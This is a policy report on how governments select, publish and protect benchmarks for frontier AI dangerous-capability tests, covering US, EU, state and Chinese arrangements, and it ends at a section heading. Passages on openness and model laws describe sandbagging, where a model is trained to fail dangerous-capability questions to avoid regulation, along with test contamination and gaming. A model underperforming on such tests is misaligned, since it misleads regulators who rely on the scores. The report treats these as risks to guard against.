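# Government-chosen benchmarks for frontier AI: who selects them, how they are published, and how they can be kept from being gamed

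## What is a government benchmark for frontier AI?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Software gives the tasks to an AI model and scores its answers. Researchers use benchmarks to track progress, and companies use them to advertise. A government benchmark is one that a public body has chosen for an official purpose. Governments usually use them to test whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) has a dangerous capability, meaning one that could help someone cause severe harm, such as by attacking computer networks or making a chemical or biological weapon.

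These tests matter more when they have legal or practical consequences. The European Union's AI Act and, since June 2026, Executive Order 14409 in the United States both provide for tests that help decide which AI models belong in a regulated group. Titles differ from law to law, so this report uses "Administrator" for whichever official or body has the authority to choose the benchmarks and act on the results. A "determination" is the Administrator's formal decision that a model does or does not belong in the regulated group, and a "suite" is the set of benchmarks used in one assessment.

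### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose an Administrator who worries about cyberattacks commissions a test of 500 questions. Each question gives the model a short program with a security flaw, and the model must find an input that triggers the flaw. A model that answers at least 300 questions correctly (60%) goes into the regulated group. A later section uses this hypothetical test in its calculations. Even this simple test has half a dozen parts, and the Administrator has to make a choice about each.

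The Administrator wants to know whether the model could help someone break into real systems, and the 500 questions are only a sample of that ability. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers to write down exactly what they mean to measure before they pick a test, and then to justify the link between the tasks and that aim. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The link needs justifying because a model might be very good at finding flaws in forty-line programs and very bad at finding its way around a company's network. Variety also helps, because if all 500 programs came from the same textbook, a quirk of that textbook could move the whole score.

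The scoring rule determines what counts as a right answer. In the invented test, software runs the program with the model's input and checks whether the flaw was triggered, so no human has to judge the answer. Scores in other formats are less clear-cut. On a 500-question multiple-choice test with four options per question, blind guessing would get about 125 right. For longer written answers, testers often have a second language model mark them against a list of criteria, and the International Network wants testers to check a sample of those marks against human judgement.

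The scoring rule also has to settle how many attempts the model gets, because this can greatly change the score. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of solving each question on any single attempt. If the score is the average over all attempts, the model gets about 33%. If a question counts as solved when any one of three independent attempts succeeds, the chance per question rises to 1 − (2/3)³, so the same model gets about 70% on the same questions. The first score is far below the threshold and the second is well above it.

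The harness, which many researchers call a "scaffold", is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. A bare harness shows the model the question and takes its first reply as the answer. A richer one lets the model run the program, read the error message and try something else. A model might, for example, score 54% in the bare harness and 64% in the richer one. Real attackers can build harnesses too, so the higher score may be more relevant.

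Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, more computing time per question, better tools or extra training. With too little elicitation, the score understates what the model can do. For example, developers train their models to refuse requests that look like hacking, and a refusal normally counts as a wrong answer. A model that refuses 225 of the 500 questions cannot score above 55%, even if it could have answered them all correctly. So testers must decide whether to run the model with its safeguards on or off, and the International Network asks them to record and justify the choice.

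Elicitation can also go wrong in the other direction, when testers keep adjusting their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score and end up with prompts that suit those particular questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and report a score only on the remaining 20–30%. In the invented test, that would leave 100 to 150 questions for the official result, which is rather few, though the Network adds that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. For simplicity, this example assumes that the Administrator has a separate stock of practice questions, so all 500 count.

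A benchmark produces a score, which means little until someone compares it with something. A score of 60% is alarming if experienced security professionals manage 55%, but probably isn't if second-year students manage 80%. The International Network recommends human baselines for this reason. The threshold, the score at which the determination changes, differs from the other parts of a benchmark because it is a judgement about risk and policy. Testing can't produce it, so someone has to decide how much capability is too much and express that as a number.

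### Other ways to judge a model

Governments have other instruments, and people often run them together with benchmarks.

In red-teaming, skilled people attack or probe a model by hand to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it, though some red-teaming is now automated. A human red team can follow a lead. If the model gives a strange half-answer about a piece of network equipment, an expert can spend the next two days on that equipment, whereas a benchmark continues with its fixed questions. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, argues that fixed benchmarks may miss harmful behaviour that nobody foresaw, and that expert adversaries may get around them. It therefore recommends using red-teaming alongside benchmarks. However, red-teaming produces a list of findings, and two teams that each spend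 a month on the same model can produce different lists, which makes it hard to base a legal threshold on them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a human uplift trial as a comparison between how people perform a task with an AI model and how they perform it without one, for example with only an internet search. For the invented Administrator, that might mean asking two groups of novices to break into the same practice network and letting only one group use the model. This would come much closer to answering the Administrator's question than the 500 questions do, because a model could answer 70% of them and still add nothing for a novice who doesn't know what to ask it. But a trial needs volunteers, supervision and time, and it has to be repeated with new volunteers for the next model.

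A training-compute threshold classifies a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, without testing the model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page as of July 2026, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities". A developer can work out the figure from its own records, even before training has finished. But regulators care about what a model can do, and the training total cannot distinguish a model that is good at cyberattacks from one that is good at poetry. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which adds nothing to the training total.

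These instruments can be used in sequence. Vanschoren proposes tiers that reserve the expensive safety tests for models that have passed a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. The International Network sees automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, with people reviewing the results from time to time.

### Why regulators want automated tests

The most obvious reason for governments to use benchmarks is that they are easy to rerun. Once the 500 questions exist, testing one more model takes only computing time and a few staff. Developers release new models and revise old ones all year round, and no government employs enough specialists to red-team every version. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement of draft guidance from the US standards institute NIST, describes such tests as particularly useful to organisations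 that are short of time, expertise or resources. Most public bodies that regulate AI are probably short of all three. The announcement also says that the tests cannot meet every objective.

Automated tests are also repeatable. If a developer disputes a result, the Administrator can rerun the test under the same conditions, or let someone else do it, as long as the testers recorded the model version, harness, prompts, and settings. The second score may still not match the first exactly, because a model's answers vary somewhat from run to run. This variation is one source of measurement error, which becomes a serious problem when a score is close to the threshold.

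A benchmark also lets a regulator compare companies' models on the same questions. The regulator has to treat companies alike, and a score of 58% against 63% looks like a fair basis for treating two of them differently. Giving every model identical prompts and tools seems fair, but a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and a low score then reflects the prompt. Tuning the prompts for each model gives a better idea of what each could do for a determined user, but it means testing them under different conditions. The International Network insists that testers mark all answers by the same criteria, but it says that how far to standardise the prompts depends on what the tester wants to learn. For dangerous capabilities, tuning the prompts seems better, since an attacker will not stick to the regulator's standard prompt.

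The Network warns that automating a test pushes testers towards abilities that a machine can easily mark, at the expense of the ones they set out to measure. For example, a machine can easily mark whether a model triggers a flaw in a small program, but not whether it stays patient over a three-week intrusion, which may matter more. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

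### What officials do with the result

An Administrator can use a score to put a model into a regulated category. This use is the closest to the invented test, where a model enters the group at 300 right answers. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for judging whether a model has high impact capabilities, and the American order has officials use classified benchmarking to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the EU, as Vanschoren notes, the label triggers stricter testing, oversight and compliance duties. A category that is too broad burdens developers whose models pose little danger, especially smaller firms, while one that is too narrow exempts dangerous models from these duties.

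A benchmark result can also decide whether or when a model is released. In the strictest version, a developer may not release a model until it passes. The American arrangement is much weaker. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for developers to voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and it rules out reading the order as authority for compulsory licensing. Even a voluntary scheme can affect release dates, and the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their timelines should allow for those 30 days.

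The mildest use of a benchmark is to inform officials' other decisions, such as which AI products a ministry should buy or which utilities need a warning about new attack methods. NIST says its centre for testing AI models, called CAISI until autumn 2026 and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. This use doesn't require a threshold. A purchasing officer can treat 59% and 61% as the same result and read the red team's findings alongside them, whereas a determination has to place a result above or below a threshold. The same benchmark may therefore be good enough for advice but too crude for a legal category.

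### Four degrees of openness

Benchmarks also differ in who can see them. Anyone can read a public benchmark's tasks, answers and scoring rule, and can run the test themselves. This lets outside researchers find mistakes in the benchmark, but it also lets developers see the answers.

A partly public benchmark has some published tasks and some private ones. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts, which Vanschoren says is meant to prevent gaming. Developers can see what kind of question to expect without seeing all the questions.

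A held-out test uses tasks that have not been published or given to developers, though its subject, method and results may be public. NIST launched a programme of this kind in the summer of 2026, at first for models that handle images as well as text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the programme aims to test models on data they have not been exposed to.

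A classified test is one that the state protects as an official secret. Only people with a security clearance and a reason to see the tasks may see them, and the method, the threshold and the scores can also be secret. An independent statistician could check the method of a held-out test without seeing the questions, but may need the government's permission to learn how a classified test works.

The labels describe the tasks, and an Administrator can decide separately what else to publish. For the invented test, the Administrator could keep the 500 questions secret while publishing the 60% threshold, the scoring rule and a few sample questions on a website.

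Some such mixture is tempting because developers need to know the rules but can train for a test they know. A company that may face months of extra duties can fairly ask to know in advance what will trigger them. But if the 500 questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data (contamination), which raises the score without a matching gain in ability. A regulator may worry more about scores that are artificially low. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities keeps them out of the regulated group. A developer who knows the questions could therefore train the model to fail them, which is one form of what researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audit procedures that are transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and for audit criteria that are protected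 against gaming. Both requests are reasonable, but the more of the test an Administrator publishes for transparency, the easier it becomes to game.

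## Who chooses the benchmarks?

Choosing an official benchmark means picking the tasks, setting the threshold and deciding what happens to a model that reaches it. A law can give these decisions to one official or divide them among several bodies. In the United States, an executive order gives the central decision to the head of an intelligence agency, while state laws leave most of the choice to the companies that build the models. A bill before Congress would bring in private testing firms. The European Union relies on a regulator.

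### The National Security Agency

The most important official in the federal arrangement is the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US military and intelligence networks. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency) joint responsibility for developing a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities. They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to do so, and had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST.

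The NSA director alone determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department representatives, but doesn't need their agreement. NIST, the government's specialist in measurement, is not on this list. Formally, its director has a say in how officials build the test but not in the threshold.

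The order is less clear about individual models. It lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" whether a model under development qualifies, but doesn't name the official who answers. The answer probably comes from the NSA, which knows the threshold and can see the classified scores.

The formal consequences of a designation are mild. A developer can offer the government early access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model before everyone else. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so that they can defend themselves. All of this is voluntary, under a framework that the government has withheld from the public. The order disclaims licensing and creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer who thinks the threshold is in the wrong place can't use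 the order to challenge it.

The voluntary system may be stricter in practice. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The group calls this a de facto licensing scheme, a loaded term for a few interventions in one month. But if companies comply whenever the government asks, calling the system voluntary does little to limit officials' power.

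There is a good case for giving a cyber test to a security agency. Its staff know how real intrusions work, so they can judge whether skill at finding flaws in forty-line programs helps much in breaking into a power company. They can also put details of real attacks into the questions, which a civilian body could not safely do, and they have long experience of keeping secrets.

However, the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at cyberattacks. A lower threshold lets the government see more models early. The agency's interests therefore differ slightly from the purpose of the test, though the director would not necessarily set the threshold too low.

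The NSA's expertise is also limited to cyber, as is the order's benchmarking. The government would need people with other expertise to assess biological or nuclear risks. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a proposal to give testing to the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories include the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The department would have 90 days from enactment to launch standardised evaluations, some of them classified. The evaluations would cover loss of control, foreign adversaries' use of AI as a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure.

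### CAISSI and the case for a standards body

NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, is the obvious civilian alternative. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its latest change of name, to CAISSI, came as NIST was changing its vocabulary more widely. By 30 September 2026, NIST's topic page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

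The centre has a weak legal footing. No statute establishes it, and Executive Order 14409 does not name it. The Commerce Department created it, so a later secretary could presumably rename it again, shrink it or close it without a vote in Congress.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would write the centre into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director, who would oversee evaluations of AI systems. The draft would also give the centre statutory funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. These changes might be temporary. The Cato Institute notes that most of the draft's major provisions, including the one establishing the centre, have a sunset clause.

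Even so, the centre already chooses benchmarks. It oversees a testing group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which draws staff from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the group had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use on unreleased models. For a published comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, the centre combined nine well-known public benchmarks, covering subjects from cybersecurity to abstract reasoning. It therefore has experience with both public and undisclosed tests, but its results have no automatic legal effect.

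Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the month before the order, proposed that the White House direct NIST and its centre to develop benchmarks and evaluation methods, then award federal contracts only to companies that had completed the resulting evaluation before deployment. Companies that did not want federal contracts would not have to complete it. The letter also noted that the centre already had agreements with frontier developers, and argued that the centre should at least be a technical adviser.

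Others want the centre to define which models count as frontier models. The Center for Data Innovation worries that legal definitions will diverge, and wants Congress to have the centre write a definition based on relevant capabilities, in consultation with the private sector. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, also from June 2026, proposes strengthening the centre and making it the government's leading institution in the field, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

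One reason a developer would like this arrangement is that NIST specializes in measurement, and a company has every right to want competent testers. Another may be that a standards body can't order anyone to do anything. The centre depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives its testers a reason to avoid tests that a company hates. A statute could fix this by making access compulsory, but then the centre would start to look like a regulator.

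The centre's place in government may also change soon. On 4 October 2026, President Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force with a 120-day remit. If the remit began that day, it would end in early February 2027. Clayton coordinates the work of the NSA and other agencies, but under Executive Order 14409 the NSA director still decides the threshold.

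### An Administrator with the power to make rules

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, has drafted two model laws that would create a new regulator. They are templates for legislators, and Congress has enacted neither. The first, announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would set up a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an Administrator whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent.

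Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024) goes through the draft clause by clause. The draft sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system starts in the lowest tier, where its developer has no obligations, if its final training run used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's figure. Above that, it is of "medium concern" unless it meets the criteria for a higher tier. The developer of a medium-concern system must register a training plan that includes the system's final scores on benchmarks that an official of the new agency selects. Mowshowitz finds this odd because there is nothing to test before training starts. Presumably the developer would have to submit a forecast.

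During training, the developer tests the system every month. If it reaches 80% on any benchmark listed in the draft's definition of "high concern", the developer must report this and stop training. The system then needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the deployment. A panel of three judges, drawn at random from the agency's appointees, decides on each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators.

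Under this rule, a score of 80% on any listed benchmark is enough to halt training. Suppose the list contains nine hard tests of dangerous capabilities and one easy test of general knowledge. If a harmless model scores 80% on the easy test, its developer has to stop training it, whatever its scores on the other nine. Whoever can add benchmarks to the list can therefore make the rule apply to almost every new model by adding one badly chosen benchmark, without changing the 80% threshold.

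Congress would enact the first list, and the Administrator could later change it. The draft lets the Administrator update its technical definitions through ordinary federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule. The Administrator must also review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *RTFB* objected that the rulemaking section was far from ordinary. The commenter read it as letting the agency tighten the rules almost at will but requiring formal findings before loosening them, and as giving the public less notice than usual.

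The draft would also make it a misdemeanour to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to attract less scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in prison plus fines. Mowshowitz thinks it should be a felony, because it amounts to lying on an application. He has a point, given that the draft sets a sentence of 10 to 25 years for knowingly submitting false statements on a permit application.

The group's second model law, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, requires developers who spend at least $1 billion on training to have independent private auditors test their systems and certify that the safeguards are adequate (Center for AI Policy, 2025). An agency, the Frontier AI Administration, then reviews the audits and can demand further safeguards before it issues a deployment permit. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledges that the law is ambitious compared with what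 Congress was discussing at the time, but describes it as roughly the minimum that would protect humanity.

A regulator can attach consequences to a test and change the test when it stops working. Rulemaking also forces it to explain its decisions in public, which the NSA director does not have to do. Mowshowitz broadly favours giving an agency this discretion, though he notes that officials can use it to favour insiders or punish companies they dislike. If fixed technical rules decide everything instead, he expects developers to look for ways around them. He wanted the statute to give the agency more guidance than the 2024 draft did. He also asked someone with government experience to read the draft, and that person thought an existing agency would handle the work better than a new one.

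### The European Commission

In the EU, the European Commission already has such powers. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Act also applies to American companies that want to operate in the EU market. The Commission's choice of tests therefore affects many of the developers that the NSA is dealing with.

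Article 51 of the Act sets out two ways a model can enter the regulated category of models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high impact capabilities, which can be presumed from its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that second route: benchmarks and evaluations, the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the model's market reach and its number of registered users. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria, set passing scores or name particular benchmarks. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore reasonably designate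 a very popular model even if its benchmark results were mediocre.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can also amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the EU's legislators. The European Parliament or the Council can block these acts. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this power with California's law, which requires only a yearly reassessment.

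A developer has more opportunity to contest its model's classification than it would under the American order. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the Article 51 requirement, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The Commission publishes the list of models in the category, so outsiders can at least see which developers the rules affect.

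Developers are still responsible for most testing. Article 55 requires those in the category to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, which leaves them plenty of choice. But under Article 92 the AI Office can run its own evaluation if a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

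Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. No American law or order now in force gives officials comparable powers based on the results of a test they chose. But the EU's procedures take time, and a hearing gives the public limited protection if a dangerous model is already on sale while it takes place.

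### Private verifiers with a government licence

Some members of Congress would prefer a market of private testers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the 269-page Great American AI Act draft would direct NIST's centre to certify private bodies, called "independent verification organizations", to audit AI companies. The draft remains a discussion document. In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of it into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

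The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, moves the licensing of verifiers from NIST's centre to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Each applicant submits a plan that lists the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use and explains how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary can license an applicant only after finding that every element of its plan is adequate and that it is independent of the AI industry. Expert panels can advise on particular risks.

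Under this bill, a verifier might include the hypothetical 500-question cyber test in its plan, and the Under Secretary would decide whether the plan was good enough. But the developer would set the 60% threshold. The bill requires large developers to publish a framework identifying the risk thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The verifier then assesses whether the framework, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

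The bill regulates developers based on their training compute (more than 10²⁶ operations) and finances, not on benchmark results. The verifiers' assessments apply to "very large" developers, which had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The Under Secretary may raise these figures, but the bill gives no power to lower them. A small company with an efficient and dangerous model could therefore escape assessment, however badly the model did on a benchmark.

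The verifier also has to judge much more than a score. The bill calls mitigation acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which it defines by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyber benchmark can help the verifier assess the risk, but it doesn't measure the benefits of a model that also helps chemists and schoolteachers, so two honest verifiers with identical scores could still disagree.

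The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that the arrangement would attract people the government struggles to hire, such as former engineers from AI companies and insurance industry veterans. The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete on how to reach them.

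Competition can also make testers lenient. Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and in the years before 2008 this produced many very generous ratings. A developer that can choose between two licensed verifiers has a similar reason to prefer the one with the easier benchmarks. The FRONTIER Act is meant to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the licence. A verifier loses its licence if technology makes its methods obsolete. It also loses it if models it has approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This penalty seems sensible, but it only works if someone other than the verifier discovers that the safeguards were inadequate.

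### Developers

American state laws rely most heavily on the companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities and how the developer assesses whether a model has reached them. The state chooses neither the tests nor the thresholds. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "light-touch" approach and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans.

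New York's RAISE Act likewise leaves developers to write their own safety protocols. The governor signed the first version in December 2025, and the state adopted an amended version in March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act (Bill S8828)*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) found that California's law and an earlier text of New York's used the same training-compute figure to define a frontier model, though they counted the compute differently. So in both states, as in the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duties are not triggered by a benchmark result. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315. OpenAI's blueprint groups it with the California and New York laws as material for a federal statute that would then override state law.

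California does give officials a small role. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department recommends updates to the law's definitions to the legislature, but can't change them itself. In making its recommendations, it must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

Developers have some advantages in choosing benchmarks. They can test a model halfway through training, when no outsider has access, and they can replace a useless benchmark within days. They also know which prompts and tools get the best results from their own models. An official who picks a test without their help may well pick a worse one than they would.

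But developers want to sell their models, and a company that chooses both the test and the threshold can choose ones that its next model will pass. Under SB 53, that isn't necessarily a breach. The company can't publish a framework and then ignore it, however, since the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Publication also lets critics point out that a test is too easy. The penalties and publication offer some protection against a careless company, but rather less against one that has written its framework carefully. And because each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, nobody can tell which of two models is more dangerous by comparing their reports.

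### China's question banks

Chinese rules prescribe tests in more detail than any of these laws, though for a different purpose. A national standards committee issued the technical document TC260-003 in February 2024. It requires providers of generative AI services to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, seems to keep this approach. The state sets the test's size, coverage and pass mark, while the provider writes the questions.

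These risks mostly concern content, such as politically forbidden statements, discrimination and violations of privacy, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into computers. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, the commentator carvao describes China's pre-release review of models as part of a system that mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control, and warns that an American safety review could drift into licensing unless it sticks to clearly defined high-risk capabilities. The Chinese method could still work for other subjects. For a cyber test, an Administrator could publish the topics, the number of questions and the pass mark, and have someone other than the developer write the questions.

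### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Legal force | Consequence of a result | Public or secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 model law | Congress at first, then the Administrator | None (model law) | At 80% on any listed benchmark, training stops and the developer needs permits | The law itself lists benchmarks |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 model law | Independent auditors test; a new agency reviews their audits | None (model law) | The agency grants a deployment permit, or demands more safeguards first | Summary does not specify |
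| Executive Order 14409 | Three departments build the test; the NSA director sets the threshold | In force since June 2026, voluntary for developers | "Covered" status, with early access for the government and trusted partners | Classified |
| EU AI Act | The Commission; developers choose most routine tests | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Extra duties; in serious cases, restriction or recall | Public criteria and list of models; the Act names no tests |
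| Great American AI Act | Private verifiers, with certification by NIST's centre | None (discussion draft) | Audit findings on a company's compliance | Developers publish frameworks and risk reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers propose tests, an Under Secretary approves them, developers set thresholds | None (bill pending in September 2026) | Corrective action | Developers publish frameworks; rules allow redactions |
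| OpenAI's blueprint | A stronger NIST centre | None (company proposal) | Depends on the eventual statute | Depends on the eventual statute |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE | Developers | Binding; New York's from January 2027 | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | Developers publish frameworks, with redactions |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | The state sets the format, providers write the questions | National standard that supports official review | Bears on permission to offer a public service | Public method, private questions |

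It would probably be best to separate choosing the tasks from setting the threshold. Choosing good tasks is technical work suited to a body like CAISSI, with help from the security agencies and developers. Setting the threshold is a political judgement, so an official who answers to elected politicians should make it and have to give reasons. Executive Order 14409 comes close to this division, but it gives measurement specialists only a consulting role and lets an intelligence chief set the threshold without having to explain it in public.

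The two jobs can't be fully separated, though. A threshold of 60% has no meaning until someone has written the questions, and a technical team that replaces easy questions with hard ones makes the rule more lenient without changing the number. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to reapprove it each time the test changes.

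## How does a regulator decide which tests to use?

A regulator has to turn a worry about harm into a set of tasks with a threshold, and the law gives little help. Even the EU's AI Act names no particular benchmarks. There isn't much technical guidance either. When NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance for automated tests, it said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". But the order of the work is fairly clear, with the danger identified first and the test chosen second. The easiest mistake is to start with a famous test and then look for a danger that it might measure.

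### From a harm to a threshold

The Administrator should start by defining the harm, including who attacks what and how bad the damage is. "Cyberattack" is too vague, because it covers both a teenager defacing a school website and a state shutting down a power grid. Suppose the Administrator behind the invented 500-question test defines the harm as a small criminal gang using an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers for a week.

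The next step is to list the abilities this requires. The gang would have to find a flaw in software that the hospital runs, write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in), and then get from the first machine to the important ones without anyone noticing. The 500 questions test little beyond finding flaws. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cyber benchmark, splits each of 430 tasks built from software vulnerabilities into three phases: analysing the flaw, writing a small demonstration that it is real, and writing an exploit, which makes 1,290 tasks in all. The split shows where a model gets stuck.

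The Administrator also needs to know what the gang can already do. If the gang can buy working exploits cheaply, a model that writes them adds little, and the Administrator would do better to test the model for whichever ability the gang lacks.

Then the Administrator has to find tasks or commission them. An existing benchmark is cheaper, and other researchers have probably found its worst mistakes, but developers also know it. Some fields, such as chemistry, have no obvious candidate. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), from a company building an automated chemistry lab, says that chemistry arguably has no universally accepted benchmark and that an ideal one would draw on unpublished experimental data. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but a model can't have memorised results that were never shared outside the lab.

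Human baselines come next, and the choice of people matters. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* described a study in which models beat human chemists in every topic of a benchmark called ChemBench. The study, then an unreviewed preprint, also found that the models couldn't reliably apply chemical reasoning or judge their own performance. So a model that beats experts on a test can't necessarily do their job. The questions probably reward wide reading, which gives language models a large advantage over working chemists. For the hospital case, the most useful comparison would be people about as skilled as the gang, with the same tools and time as the model.

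The Administrator also has to check the scoring. This is easiest in cyber, where software can run the answer, and *CyberDualEval* includes a smaller subset scored this way. Chemistry tests often rely on a second language model to mark answers, because evaluators won't make a nerve agent to check whether a model's recipe was right. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific hazards, argues that these markers lack expertise in the subject and rely on superficial features of the wording, though it isn't neutral, since it promotes its own scoring method as the solution. For example, an answer with the right vocabulary but the wrong temperature would look competent to a non-chemist but wouldn't work. Chemists should therefore provide the human marks that the International Network wants as a check.

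It makes sense to set the threshold only after that. Ideally, it would be absolute, set at the score where a model starts to give the hospital gang real help. Finding that score requires knowing how scores relate to real attacks, and evidence of this is scarce. The alternative is a relative threshold, which puts a model in the regulated group if it does at least as well as some reference model. This is much easier, but it only shows which models are ahead. Either way, the Administrator should fix the rule before seeing the companies' scores, to avoid the temptation to set the threshold just above or below a particular company's score.

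### What makes a good test

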